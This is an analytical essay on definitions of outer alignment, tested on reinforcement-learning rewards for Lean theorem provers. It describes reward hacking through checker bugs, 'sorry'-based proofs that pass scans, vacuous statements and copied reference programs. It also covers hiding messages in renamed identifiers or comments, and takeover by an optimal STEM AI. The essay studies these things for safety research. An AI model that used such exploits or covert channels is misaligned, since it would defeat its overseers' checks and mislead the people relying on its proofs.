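# Testing definitions of outer alignment on theorem-proving rewards

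## What a proof checker rewards, and what "outer aligned" was meant to say

In AI safety research, a training objective, such as a loss function or a reward, is outer aligned when it matches what its designers want. The term describes only the objective, not how a model trained on it will behave. Researchers agree on this much, but they have proposed different exact definitions, which classify some rewards differently.

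Definitions of outer alignment can disagree about a reward for theorem proving. A model writes proofs in a formal language, a program checks each proof, and the model earns a point for each one the program accepts. The checker is software, which has bugs, and the people or models that write the statements to be proved make mistakes. A policy that earned the most reward possible might exploit either, even though there is no human rater to flatter and the checker should reject bad proofs. Whether the reward still counts as outer aligned depends on the definition and on exactly what the checker checks.

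### A reward of one or zero

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does. At any moment the model follows a policy, a rule that fixes what it outputs for each input, or with what probability. For a prover the input is a statement and the output is the text of a proof. Training samples outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In theorem proving the score is typically a binary success signal on a finished proof, as Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, notes. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the reward is 1 if the output proves the statement and 0 if it does not. Writing R(s, p) for the reward that proof p earns on statement s, training tries to raise

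J(π) = E[R(s, p)],

the average reward when s comes from the training set and p comes from the policy π.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a typical case. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave each proof a reward of 1 if the proof assistant Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. (Early in training they also rewarded proofs that followed the plan in the model's own reasoning.) At each step, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the 32 candidates for each problem. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each candidate's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If Lean accepts 16 of the 32, each accepted proof gets a weight of +1. If Lean accepts only one, that proof gets a weight of √31, about +5.6, and each failure gets about −0.18,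 so a rare success changes the model a lot, regardless of why Lean accepted it. If Lean accepts all of them or none, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem, which is a good reason to train on problems that are hard but solvable, as Ren and colleagues did.

Lean can also check each step of a proof separately, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses the results as a denser signal. A single verdict on the whole proof is still the simplest version and the one to keep in mind.

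### From text to kernel

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language and have a machine check them. Here is a small theorem, adapted from the textbook chapter Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*:

```
theorem test (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It takes two propositions A and B, a proof `ha` of A and a proof `hb` of B, and concludes "A and B and A". The indented lines are the proof. During prover training, the statement normally comes from the dataset and the model writes the proof.

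The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes what happens next. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Then the elaborator translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the language people write in. The indented lines are tactics, that is, instructions for building a proof, and the elaborator carries them out. The first `apply And.intro` splits the goal into two smaller ones, A and "B and A". The line `exact ha` settles the first, and the remaining lines split and settle the other. The tactics leave behind a single expression, the proof term:

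```
fun A B ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

This is a function that takes the two propositions, A and B, and a proof of each. It returns a pair whose first part proves A and whose second part is another pair, which proves B and A. In Lean's logic, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking its type.

The kernel, the small core of the system, does that job. It works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, bases the correctness of a proof on this one comparison. In the example the two match. If the elaborator had produced `⟨hb, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩`, the first part would have had type B where the statement requires A, and the kernel would have rejected it. How the term was produced doesn't matter, so even if a tactic is very complicated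 or wrong, the worst it should be able to do is produce a term that the kernel rejects. This is why the designers kept the kernel small, and why independent programmers have rewritten it in other languages so that users can check one version against another.

Some proofs rest on axioms, which are constants that Lean accepts as having a certain type without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, but users can declare more, and Lean has no way to check that a new axiom is consistent with the rest. The manual's chapter *Axioms* declares an axiom of type False, a contradiction from which every statement follows, and then proves that 2 = 5.

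One more axiom matters for training. A user can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished part of a proof, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx`, which proves anything. The kernel accepts the resulting term because it has the right type, and Lean prints a warning rather than an error. A training script that only checked whether the file compiled would therefore give a reward of 1 for the single word `sorry` on every theorem in the dataset. Scripts used in practice also scan for `sorry`, but *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) found proofs that passed such a scan and still depended on `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` is a more reliable test because it lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

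### Three relations and two joints

"Lean accepted the proof" runs together things that can come apart. Take a formal statement s and a proof text p. Three relations matter:

- accepts(s, p): the checking pipeline accepts p as a proof of s. The pipeline is everything between the model's text and the reward, which means the parser, the elaborator, the kernel, the scripts that read Lean's messages, and also the operating system and the hardware.
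- valid(s, p): p is a valid proof of s in Lean's logic, with the three usual axioms. This is a mathematical fact, and no program enters into it.
- faithful(s): s says what was meant. The formal statement expresses the same claim as the informal problem behind it.

The reward is 1 when accepts(s, p) holds and 0 otherwise. Its definition uses neither of the other relations. *Rewarding the Unlikely* describes the reward as 1 if "y proves x" and has the Lean verifier return it, which treats acceptance and validity as one relation. This shorthand is harmless as long as the two agree.

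A checker can accept an output that is not a valid proof. In this report, an exploit is an output that earns the reward without being a valid proof. It might rely on a soundness bug (an error in the kernel that lets a false statement through) or on a script that overlooks a warning. It might also tamper with its surroundings, since elaboration can run arbitrary computations and Lean therefore executes the model's output as well as checking it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or compromise the system. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool named comparator, which matches the statement against a trusted copy, builds the proof in a sandbox, and can pass the result to several independently written kernels. Practice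 has been looser. Jason Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat forum, complained that Lean has "no clear notion of 'correctness'", especially in adversarial situations such as an AI proof.

The pipeline can also make the opposite error and reject a valid proof because checking it takes too long. That proof then earns no reward, but the error doesn't reward anything that is not a proof.

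The second gap is between validity and faithfulness. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but, in the manual's words, "not whether it is the intended statement". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something important, points out how easy it is to define a complicated-looking statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it.

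The slip can be tiny. Suppose someone wants to formalize the theorem that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, and types the inequality the wrong way round:

```
theorem four_squares (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) :
    ∃ a b c d : Nat, n = a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

No natural number is less than zero, so the hypothesis `h` can never hold, and the theorem is true whatever it concludes. Logicians call such a statement vacuous. The last line proves it by showing that `h` is impossible, without using any facts about squares. The proof is valid, and a flawless checker would accept it.

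An exploit is a fault in p, which the model writes, while a vacuous or otherwise unfaithful statement is a fault in s, which the model receives. A model that proves such a statement has done what a careful mathematician would do with the same text. This distinction is less clear in software verification, where models may write the specification as well as the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that they can then hack the reward with weak or vacuous specifications. A prover that works from a fixed list of statements can't do this, but the list can still contain unfaithful ones. Ren and colleagues trained partly on problems from autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean, and a translation can be well-formed Lean but misstate the original problem.

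No improvement to the checker repairs the second joint. The manual lists several things that a user must still trust after a proof has passed comparator. Two of them, the security of the sandbox and the absence of a bug common to every kernel, belong to the first joint. The soundness of Lean's logic belongs to neither joint, because "valid" here means valid in that logic. The absence of human error in the theorem statement belongs to the second joint.

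The training signal also does not reveal a break at either joint. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) with such a gap built in deliberately. A language model has to carry out a series of replacements. A correct answer gets every replacement in the final answer right, but the verifier checks only the last pair. All correct answers pass, but so do some wrong ones, and both earn the same reward. An algorithm that receives only the reward has no basis for preferring the correct answers to the wrong ones that pass.

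### Where the split between outer and inner comes from

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, drew the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Their subject was trained models that themselves search for outputs scoring high on some objective. In such a case there are two objectives to keep track of. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among models, and in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected reward. The mesa-objective is the one that the model's own search uses. No programmer wrote it. It is whatever training happened to produce, provided that it led to good scores. (Many models may run no such search, and then there is no mesa-objective.)

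Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The paper illustrates an inner alignment failure with an agent in a maze that earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so the agent may learn to go to doors or to go to red things. Both habits earn full reward in training, but going to red things fails in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. On the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger stressed that one cannot tell such models apart by their behavior on the training data.

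In the maze example, the problem is inside the model, and nobody faults the reward. The question about proof checkers is only about the rule that assigns reward, whatever the prover has learned to pursue.

The 2019 paper names that question, describing outer alignment as eliminating the gap between the reward and the intended goal, but it doesn't specify how to tell whether a gap exists. Later writers have tried comparing the reward with the goal on every output that any policy might produce, comparing them only on the outputs that training sampled, and asking what the designer had in mind when choosing the reward. The "intended goal" is also ambiguous. The designer of a prover might want valid proofs of the listed statements, proofs of the theorems that those statements were supposed to express, or a model that is good at mathematics.

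### Why this is a hard test, and four cases to run it on

Most rewards have gaps that show up quickly. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics chips, with rewards based on automatic checks. In early experiments, a smaller model often cheated by copying the reference program it was supposed to replace, or by writing code that fell back on it. When a model cannot yet write a correct program, the cheating outputs are likely to be the only ones that earn any reward, and the normalization then reinforces them disproportionately, through the same effect as the √31 above.

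Theoretical results also give reasons for pessimism. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a stand-in for the true reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They show that leaving a few terms out of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions, usually fails to produce such a stand-in.

Compared with these, a proof checker is close to the best reward anyone has. It applies exact rules, and independent programmers can rebuild its core and compare results. That makes it a hard test for a definition of outer alignment. If this reward doesn't meet a definition, few others will, and a term that rules out nearly every reward is not much use for choosing between them. A defender of the definition could answer that nearly every reward deserves to be ruled out. If a definition counted the reward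 as outer aligned even while a model was collecting points for bogus proofs, critics could object that the definition was too lenient.

How much the flaws matter also depends on whether the model finds them during training. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a post on the Lean forum, GasStationManager (2025) argued that rewarding a model directly for passing the checker is fine if the checker is perfect, but that with enough exploration models will find any flaw it has. This is a prediction about training, and it is best kept separate from the question of what the reward is. Four cases keep the two separate by using the same prover and training method throughout and varying only the pipeline, the statements and the sampled outputs.

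1. Sound checker with faithful statements. The pipeline accepts only valid proofs, whatever text a policy might produce, and every statement in the training set says what its author meant. This is an idealization, since nobody has verified a real pipeline all the way down to the hardware.

2. Bug never met in training. Every statement is faithful, but the pipeline has a bug, and one particular kind of text gets it to accept a proof of False. With that text a policy could earn the reward on any statement, including false ones. In the whole of training the model never happened to write it, so every point it received was for a valid proof.

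3. Bug met and rewarded in training. The pipeline and the statements are the same as in case 2, but some of the sampled outputs triggered the bug and earned 1. On a hard theorem where the other 31 attempts failed, such an output got the full weight of 5.6.

4. Vacuous statement in the training set. The checker is sound, but one of the statements is like the four-squares theorem with its inequality reversed. The model writes the one-line proof and earns 1. The proof is valid, and nobody wanted the theorem.

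Cases 2 and 3 have the same reward function and differ only in what the model happened to write during training. Under a definition that refers only to the reward function and the intended goal, either both cases are outer aligned or neither is.

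## Judging a reward by its optimal policies

In a paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described outer alignment as aligning the loss function "with the intended goal", but they did not define "aligning". (A loss is a reward with the sign flipped, so training tries to lower it.) The strictest reading would require the loss to equal the goal up to a change of scale. Hubinger thought this nearly impossible to achieve, and in 2020 he suggested a weaker test, which a loss function passes if every model that reaches the lowest loss any model can achieve is aligned.

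### Two versions of the definition

Hubinger called the property "outer aligned at optimum". A loss function has it if every possible model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals, as Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* reports the definition. Hubinger's own gloss on "aligned" was that the models are "at least trying to do what we want". In symbols, let L(M) be the loss of model M and L* the lowest loss that any model achieves. Then L is outer aligned at optimum if

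for every M with L(M) = L*, M is trying to do what we want.

A reward of one or zero makes it easy to say which policies are optimal. Write A(s) for the set of texts that the checking pipeline accepts for statement s, and D(s) for the frequency of s in training. The average reward is then

J(π) = Σ D(s) · π(A(s) | s),

where π(A(s) | s) is the probability that the policy answers s with an accepted text. No term in the sum can exceed D(s), and a term is stuck at zero if A(s) is empty. So a policy is optimal exactly when it always gives an accepted text for every training statement that has one. Which accepted text it gives makes no difference to its score.

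The definition applies to every optimal policy, so one bad policy is enough for the reward to fail, even if the others are harmless and training would almost certainly find a harmless one.

The word "trying" puzzled at least one early reader, who asked why a literally optimal model wouldn't simply do what we want. Hubinger was thinking of imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can ask that same model questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of this process as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. Hubinger wanted to call a model that perfectly imitates this tree aligned, even though it would reproduce the honest mistakes of the people in it.

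Under a later version of the definition, an objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", are intent aligned. Whether an agent is intent aligned depends on its behavioral objective, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from what the agent does. The agent passes if a policy that pursued this goal perfectly would be impact aligned. An agent is impact aligned if it takes no action that we would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic.

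Suppose one prover botches long proofs but submits only honest attempts. An observer would infer that its goal is to write valid proofs. An agent that pursued this goal flawlessly would do nothing objectionable, so the prover is intent aligned despite its failures. Suppose another prover writes valid proofs when they are short but triggers a checker bug when they are long. The goal that best explains its behavior is to get the checker to accept its proofs. An agent that pursued that goal flawlessly would submit some bogus proofs, so this prover is not intent aligned.

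Critics of the later version complained that nobody knows what the ideal observer would do. Several goals usually fit the same behavior. If a prover has never had a chance to cheat, its behavior fits the goals of producing valid proofs and producing accepted texts equally well, but the definition requires the observer to pick one.

Hubinger explains in a footnote that "infinite data" means the model should have optimal loss on all the data points it ever encounters, not that the dataset is infinite. Hubinger confirmed that this includes data from deployment, when people use the finished model. In reinforcement learning, the model should follow the optimal policy for the environment it actually experiences.

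### Why anyone should care about an optimum that no model reaches

Real training runs stop well short of the lowest possible loss. Hubinger's defense of judging a reward by its optimal policies starts from the fact that loss functions outlast the models trained on them. Researchers still train image classifiers, but no longer with the plain network designs they once used. Similarly, a laboratory can keep a reward for accepted Lean proofs and use it to train a stronger model every few months. It is therefore useful to know facts about the reward that will still hold when the model changes.

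The danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes it hard, so a loss function may work well with current models and fail with stronger ones. If all the optimal models are aligned, the loss function at least still tracks the goal when it is fully optimized.

Suppose a Lean pipeline has a bug that only an obscure construction of several hundred lines can trigger. Some optimal policies exploit it, so the reward fails the definition now, even though no current prover comes close to finding the bug, the training logs are clean, and the reward looks perfect. The best argument for judging a reward by its optimal policies is that the result doesn't depend on how capable current models are.

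The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so a reward can pass even if policies just below the optimum are terrible. Hubinger granted that training can go wrong on the way to the optimum. A model may learn a different goal that happens to score well, or behave well only until training ends, and both are problems for inner alignment.

*Misaligned by Design* (2025), a paper on machine-learned classifiers such as those that diagnose pneumonia, defines "external alignment" as a property of a loss function together with a decision rule. The loss has to produce a model that, when combined with the rule, maximizes the human's expected utility. In theorem proving, a laboratory that reruns every proof through a second kernel before relying on it might meet this definition, while another that trains on the same reward but skips this step might not. Hubinger's definition applies to the objective alone,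 so the result is the same for both laboratories. That makes it useful for comparing rewards, but it doesn't account for even simple precautions taken outside training.

Even "the objective alone" includes the training data as much as the scoring rule. J is an average, so it is undefined until we specify what it is taken over, and adding theorems to the training set changes which policies are optimal.

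### The verdicts on STEM AI and Microscope AI

In the overview of eleven proposals, Hubinger applied this definition of outer alignment to each one by asking, of a model that was trying to optimize for the training objective, "would we like that model?" Two of the proposals resemble the case of a prover.

STEM AI is a plan to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while using transparency tools to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. The overview cites theorem proving as an area where machine learning had already made progress. Hubinger judged STEM AI probably not outer aligned, because in the limit the best such models would have convergent instrumental goals. These are subgoals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any final goal and could bring a model into conflict with people. The plan might still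 work overall if training never produced such a model, and Hubinger thought keeping humans out of the training data could help prevent that outcome.

Microscope AI is a plan to train a model to predict data and then, instead of letting it act, study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. Hubinger judged this probably not outer aligned either, for a different reason. The theoretically ideal predictor starts from a universal prior, which assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis and more to simpler ones. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has argued that this prior is malign because some of the simple hypotheses describe worlds that contain agents. Those agents might predict our data correctly until they gain influence over the predictions, and then use that influence. Hubinger noted that the argument relies on an uncomputable limit and that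 practical approximations could be fine.

The two-sentence verdict on STEM AI names no particular loss function and omits the supporting argument. Rohin Shah supplied a version of that argument in a comment on Finnveden's post. If the objective is to do the best possible science, the literally optimal AI takes over the world to get computers, robots and laboratories. That is plausible for an open-ended objective, but the reward for Lean proofs is capped at 1 per statement, so a policy that already proves every provable statement would gain nothing from more computers.

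The answer changes somewhat for policies limited to a fixed amount of hardware. There are many theorems these policies can't prove, and extra computing power would raise their scores. But a prover that writes one text and stops can acquire computing power only if the text does something besides prove the theorem. Whether the text can do that depends on how well the pipeline confines it. So applying the STEM AI verdict to provers requires an argument about the particular setup.

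STEM AI is less hypothetical now than in 2020, when Hubinger left open how well machine learning would do on hard problems of this kind. In November 2026 the Lean community announced its full confidence in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) reported that the proof was AI-assisted.

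Hubinger's position on prediction has also changed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that training on a purely predictive loss should, even in the limit, yield "a predictor, not an agent". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier verdict on Microscope AI. The essay also defines outer alignment differently, as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and says this is hard because there is no ground truth. Lean comes close to supplying ground truth for the validity of a proof, so a prover's reward would be one of the easier cases under this definition, as long as overseers don't also have to judge whether the statements are right.

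### A twin with identical outputs

If it succeeds, one objection to the 2020 definition rules out nearly every loss function. Suppose M is any optimal model, and M′ gives the same output as M on every input but begins each run by hacking the operating system or simulating minds that suffer. If the loss depends only on outputs, then L(M′) = L(M) = L*, so M′ is also optimal, though it is clearly not trying to do what we want. Therefore no loss function that depends only on outputs is outer aligned at optimum, unless it has no optimal models.

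The argument applies directly to a prover. The reward depends on the statement and the proof text and contains no information about what else the model did while writing the proof.

The objector conceded that a loss could avoid this problem by depending on more than the output, for example by including a penalty on the model's internals. A reward could in principle penalize unexplained computation this way, though the usual reward for theorem proving doesn't.

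Hubinger's replies to related questions suggest two other responses to the objection. The first is to count every channel through which the model affects the world as part of its output. M and M′ are then different functions, because M′ writes to the operating system. But unless the loss also responds to that channel, both still score L*, and the loss function still fails the definition because of M′. The second is to restrict the class of models. Hubinger agreed that the definition is relative to such a class, and he called the one he had used, the class of all functions, "obviously too large" but fully general. If the class contains only neural networks that multiply matrices inside a sandbox and emit text, it may not include a twin that hacks the operating system.

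Restricting the class of models looks like the better reply, but someone then has to decide which models are possible. That decision depends on hardware, sandboxing and network design, which were supposed to be irrelevant to a property of the objective. Without some such restriction, every output-based reward fails the definition, so Hubinger's own judgment that imitative amplification is probably outer aligned only makes sense if the class is restricted.

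### Memorized proofs and future statements

Another objection is that J averages over a finite training set, so a policy's behavior on other inputs doesn't affect it. A lookup table with one accepted proof for each training theorem achieves the maximum. On a new theorem, the table could print nonsense or hostile code and still be optimal. The definition covers every optimal policy, including this one, so the reward would fail it even with a perfectly sound checker and faithful statements.

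The footnote on infinite data addresses this problem. If the model must have optimal loss on every input it is ever given, in deployment as well as training, then the table stops being optimal as soon as a user submits a provable theorem that isn't in it. Hubinger rejected a suggestion to extend the requirement to every input the model *could* encounter, saying this would be stronger than necessary and harder to define because it relies on a counterfactual.

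Another commenter doubted that this answered the objection. A model receives only finitely many inputs, so a big enough lookup table would be optimal even by the footnote's standard. This seems harmless as far as outputs go, since nobody is affected by what the table would output for a theorem that nobody submits. The term "intent aligned" is harder to apply, because it is odd to attribute any goal to a table, aligned or not. But if memorization never counts as intent aligned, no objective can meet the definition, because memorization is always among the optimal strategies.

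The footnote also makes a reward's outer alignment depend partly on what people will ask the model to prove, a consequence that matters more for provers. Two laboratories with the same pipeline and training theorems could get different verdicts because their users submit different statements.

Hubinger also admitted that the original reward function "might not really be well-defined over the whole world", and said that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept where it isn't. For example, the designers of a household robot may have written a reward for tidy rooms without considering what the reward should be during a flood. Theorem proving has less of this problem, because a pipeline returns some verdict, or runs out of time, for any pair of texts. But writing the reward as R(s, p) assumes that the verdict depends only on those two texts. If a text alters the checker while Lean is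 processing it, the reward for the next proof also depends on what came before, and R(s, p) no longer describes it.

### Does a correct answer leave room for anything else?

Finnveden takes the footnote literally and argues that the verdicts on Microscope AI and STEM AI were mistaken, at least for some versions of each. Imitating a person amounts to predicting what they will do and then doing it. If optimal prediction were malign, imitative amplification would be malign too, but Hubinger had rated it as probably outer aligned.

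Finnveden's explanation is that the many universal priors make different predictions, so some do better than others. If malign agents inside a hypothesis want to use their influence, they have to give a wrong answer at that moment and lose accuracy. The predictor that is right about everything it encounters therefore can't be under their control. A model that gets every STEM question right has, in Finnveden's phrase, no "wiggle room to optimise against us". A predictor that behaves well in training and later acts against its users is not optimal, so its failure is one of inner alignment. Shah agreed with this classification because predicting from a universal prior is a learning process, while the definition is about the loss at the optimum.

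One commenter suspected that Finnveden was changing the definition because the old one was too hard to satisfy. Finnveden replied that the footnote already implied the result. Another commenter pointed out that if an optimal model correctly predicts everything it will ever encounter, then getting such a model is the whole problem of prediction, and this reading counts all of it as inner alignment. The claim that prediction is outer aligned would then be true but would settle very little.

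Defining optimal performance also requires a source of correct answers. There is no obvious source for internet text, and Finnveden ends up considering a distribution over possible histories weighted by quantum probabilities, which he concedes is contrived. He finds optimal performance unambiguous where code can verify success, as in chess. Theorem proving is like chess in this respect. If Lean accepts a text as a proof of a statement, the text earns 1, the maximum reward, so it is certainly optimal for that statement. It remains unclear which statements count, and Shah thought the choice of distribution was an especially hard part of the definition.

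Provers fit the argument badly in another respect. A question with one correct answer gives the model no choice of correct answer, but every theorem has infinitely many proofs. A model can rename the intermediate facts in a proof without affecting its validity. If a proof contains 20 names and the model has two choices for each, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions, all of which earn a reward of 1, and the model can encode a 20-bit message by choosing among them. Comments leave even more room for messages, because Lean ignores them and they can contain any text.

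Finnveden allows for questions with several optimal answers. The definition covers every optimal model, so one has to check every combination of these answers. For a prover, one combination is a policy that gives a valid proof of every theorem and attaches a comment designed to manipulate the mathematician who reads it.

Finnveden and Shah argued over this sort of channel. Suppose some string of text would drive the researchers who read it mad, so they handed control of the world to the model. If optimal means the lowest total loss over all of history, an optimal model might write that string and then feed itself easy questions. Finnveden prefers to define optimal as getting each question right as it comes, which he thinks is closer to what training selects for. A model that wrote the string would usually get the current question wrong. He would also leave side channels out of the definition,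 because otherwise any model with a powerful side channel would fail, even if it had no incentive to use it.

The usual way of training a prover fits Shah's preferred reading. GRPO compares a candidate proof with other candidates for the same theorem, so a candidate that somehow made the next batch easier would get no credit for it. Shah warned that an outer loop that tunes the training settings could bring back the long-term incentive. A laboratory runs such a loop if it does many training runs and keeps the one with the highest total score.

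Shah mainly objected that a system with no way to do harm is safe whatever it wants, so calling it aligned is meaningless. He asked about an image classifier whose training labels have dogs and cats swapped, and then about one whose labels call humans gorillas. If both losses are still outer aligned at optimum, the term no longer reflects what people want. If neither is, the ordinary classifier fails too, because its categories could always be better. Finnveden answered that he would call the bad classifier aligned but less useful, though he had some sympathy for the view that the question makes no sense.

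### What the definition says about the four cases

Applying the definition to a prover requires deciding what an aligned prover is. The verdicts below use three standards, each stricter than the last. All three follow the footnote and include the statements users will submit.

| Case | Every proof it gets credit for is valid | It also serves what the author of the statement meant | It also does no harm through anything it writes |
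|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound checker, faithful statements | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 2. Bug never met in training | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 3. Bug met and rewarded in training | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 4. Vacuous statement in the training set | Pass | Fail, if silence counts against it | Fail |

Case 1 passes the validity standard by construction, because an optimal policy answers every provable statement with an accepted text and every accepted text is a valid proof. The verdict on what authors meant also assumes that users' statements are faithful. Case 1 fails the strictest standard, partly because of the comments and partly because some statements have no proof. For those statements every output earns 0, so every output is optimal, and the definition has to cover policies that answer them with any text at all. An engineer could close most of these gaps by discarding the text and telling the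 user only whether Lean accepted it. Shah would say that the narrow channel had closed the gaps and that the reward was no better aligned.

For case 2, suppose an optimal policy gives only valid proofs. If we replace its proof of one theorem with the text that triggers the bug, the new text is not a proof but still earns 1, so J is unchanged and the altered policy is also optimal. One such policy is enough for the reward to fail; whether an optimal prover ever has to use the bug is a separate question. The reward can pass only under a weaker standard of alignment. Hubinger's list of unacceptable actions runs from "bad" to "catastrophic", and a bogus proof of an exercise is merely bad. Someone who cares only about catastrophes could pass the reward, provided that nobody used the same pipeline to certify something like a reactor's control software.

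Case 3 gets the same verdict as case 2 because the definition doesn't depend on which outputs were sampled. A supporter of the definition will find this right, since the reward was flawed in both cases. An engineer who has just watched training reinforce the bug may find it strange that the definition doesn't distinguish the two cases, and some researchers hold that rewards a model never receives don't matter.

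In case 4, any optimal policy has to prove the vacuous version of the four-squares theorem, since that is the only way to earn the point. One optimal policy is also helpful, because it adds a comment saying that no natural number is less than zero and that the author probably typed the inequality backwards. Another submits the same one-line proof and says nothing. The definition covers both, so the verdict depends on whether the silent prover is "trying to do what we want". It is if the designers wanted proofs of the statements on the list, but probably not if they wanted proofs of the theorems those statements were supposed to express. If it isn't, a single typo in the dataset is enough to make the reward outer misaligned. Finnveden's answer about the mislabeled classifier suggests a milder verdict, that the prover is aligned but the dataset has made it slightly less useful.

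## Judging a reward by what it pays in training

Hubinger's definition covers every way a policy could earn the maximum reward, including ways no model has tried. Other researchers start from the training data and the scores the model received on it.

### Definitions that start from the data

Jacob Hilton (2022), in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, framed outer alignment as a matter of data quality. The data should favor aligned behavior over unaligned behavior, and there is a problem if errors in them put an unaligned policy ahead. Replying to a reader, Hilton gave a more exact version for reinforcement learning. If J is the average reward on the training distribution, there must be an aligned policy π such that

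J(π) > J(π′) for every unaligned policy π′.

This condition is close to Hubinger's definition. If it holds, π beats every unaligned policy, so every optimal policy is aligned. Conversely, if every optimal policy is aligned, any of them beats every unaligned policy, because an unaligned policy that tied with it would also be optimal. The two conditions are therefore equivalent if an optimal policy exists and J averages over the same inputs in both. An optimal policy always exists for a prover, so the definitions differ only in their inputs. Hubinger includes every input the model receives in deployment, while Hilton includes only those it received in training.

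The reader had objected that many policies earn the same training reward, and that some of them will behave badly elsewhere. If "aligned" covers behavior everywhere, a lookup table that misbehaves on new theorems earns as much training reward as the best aligned policy, and the inequality fails. Hilton answered that the post was about outer alignment and wasn't meant to downplay robustness. So the inequality is useful only if "aligned" refers to what a policy does on the training statements.

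Rohin Shah has described a definition that classifies a model's failure by the feedback it got in training, without comparing policies. The failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the model still went wrong on new inputs. Shah noted that "bad" needs its own definition. Good feedback might only have to reward good outputs and no others, or it might also have to check that the model produced them for good reasons. A reward that depends only on the proof text can't check the model's reasons.

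In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo (2022) classifies misbehavior by its cause. The failure is outer if incorrect training rewards caused it and inner if inductive biases did. Inductive biases are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to generalize in one way rather than another. Rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehavior. If correcting a few data points would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer.

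A training log can contain a bad reward that did no damage. Shah's question still has an answer, since the feedback was bad, but under Ngo's approach there is no failure to explain.

### A reward that no model received

The best argument for looking only at the scored data is that a reward affects the model only through the scores it gives in training. Suppose a laboratory trains a prover twice on deterministic hardware, from the same starting weights and with the same random seed. The first run uses a kernel with a bug and the second uses a repaired kernel. If no output in the first run triggers the bug, both kernels give the same scores, so the updates and the next outputs are also the same, and the two runs end with identical weights. A definition that passes one reward and fails the other would therefore distinguish between rewards that had the same effect on the model.

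A commenter on Shah's list concluded that it is silly to classify a model's failures by a reward it never received. Shah had similarly argued that correcting feedback doesn't change the system you get if the feedback was wrong only on inputs that never came up.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide some mathematics for this. They score each output for a trait and ask how the trait's average level changes in one training step. For a prover, let s be 1 if an output triggers the bug and 0 otherwise, and let T be the average of s, which is the probability that the model writes an exploit. Let ω be the factor by which the update multiplies an output's probability. Then

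ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where the covariance is over the model's own outputs before the update. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, for a trait whose score doesn't change with the update. Since s is only ever 0 or 1 and ω averages 1, it simplifies to ΔT = T(m − 1), where m is the average of ω among exploits. If T is zero, it stays at zero. Soubki and colleagues make the same observation about a small simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each: a trait that none of the answers display can neither rise nor fall.

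A language model, by contrast, typically gives every text some probability, however small. T may be one in a billion, in which case an exploit was possible even though none came up. Also, m can differ from 1 without any exploit in the sample, because all outputs share the same weights and an update that favors one proof changes the probability of others.

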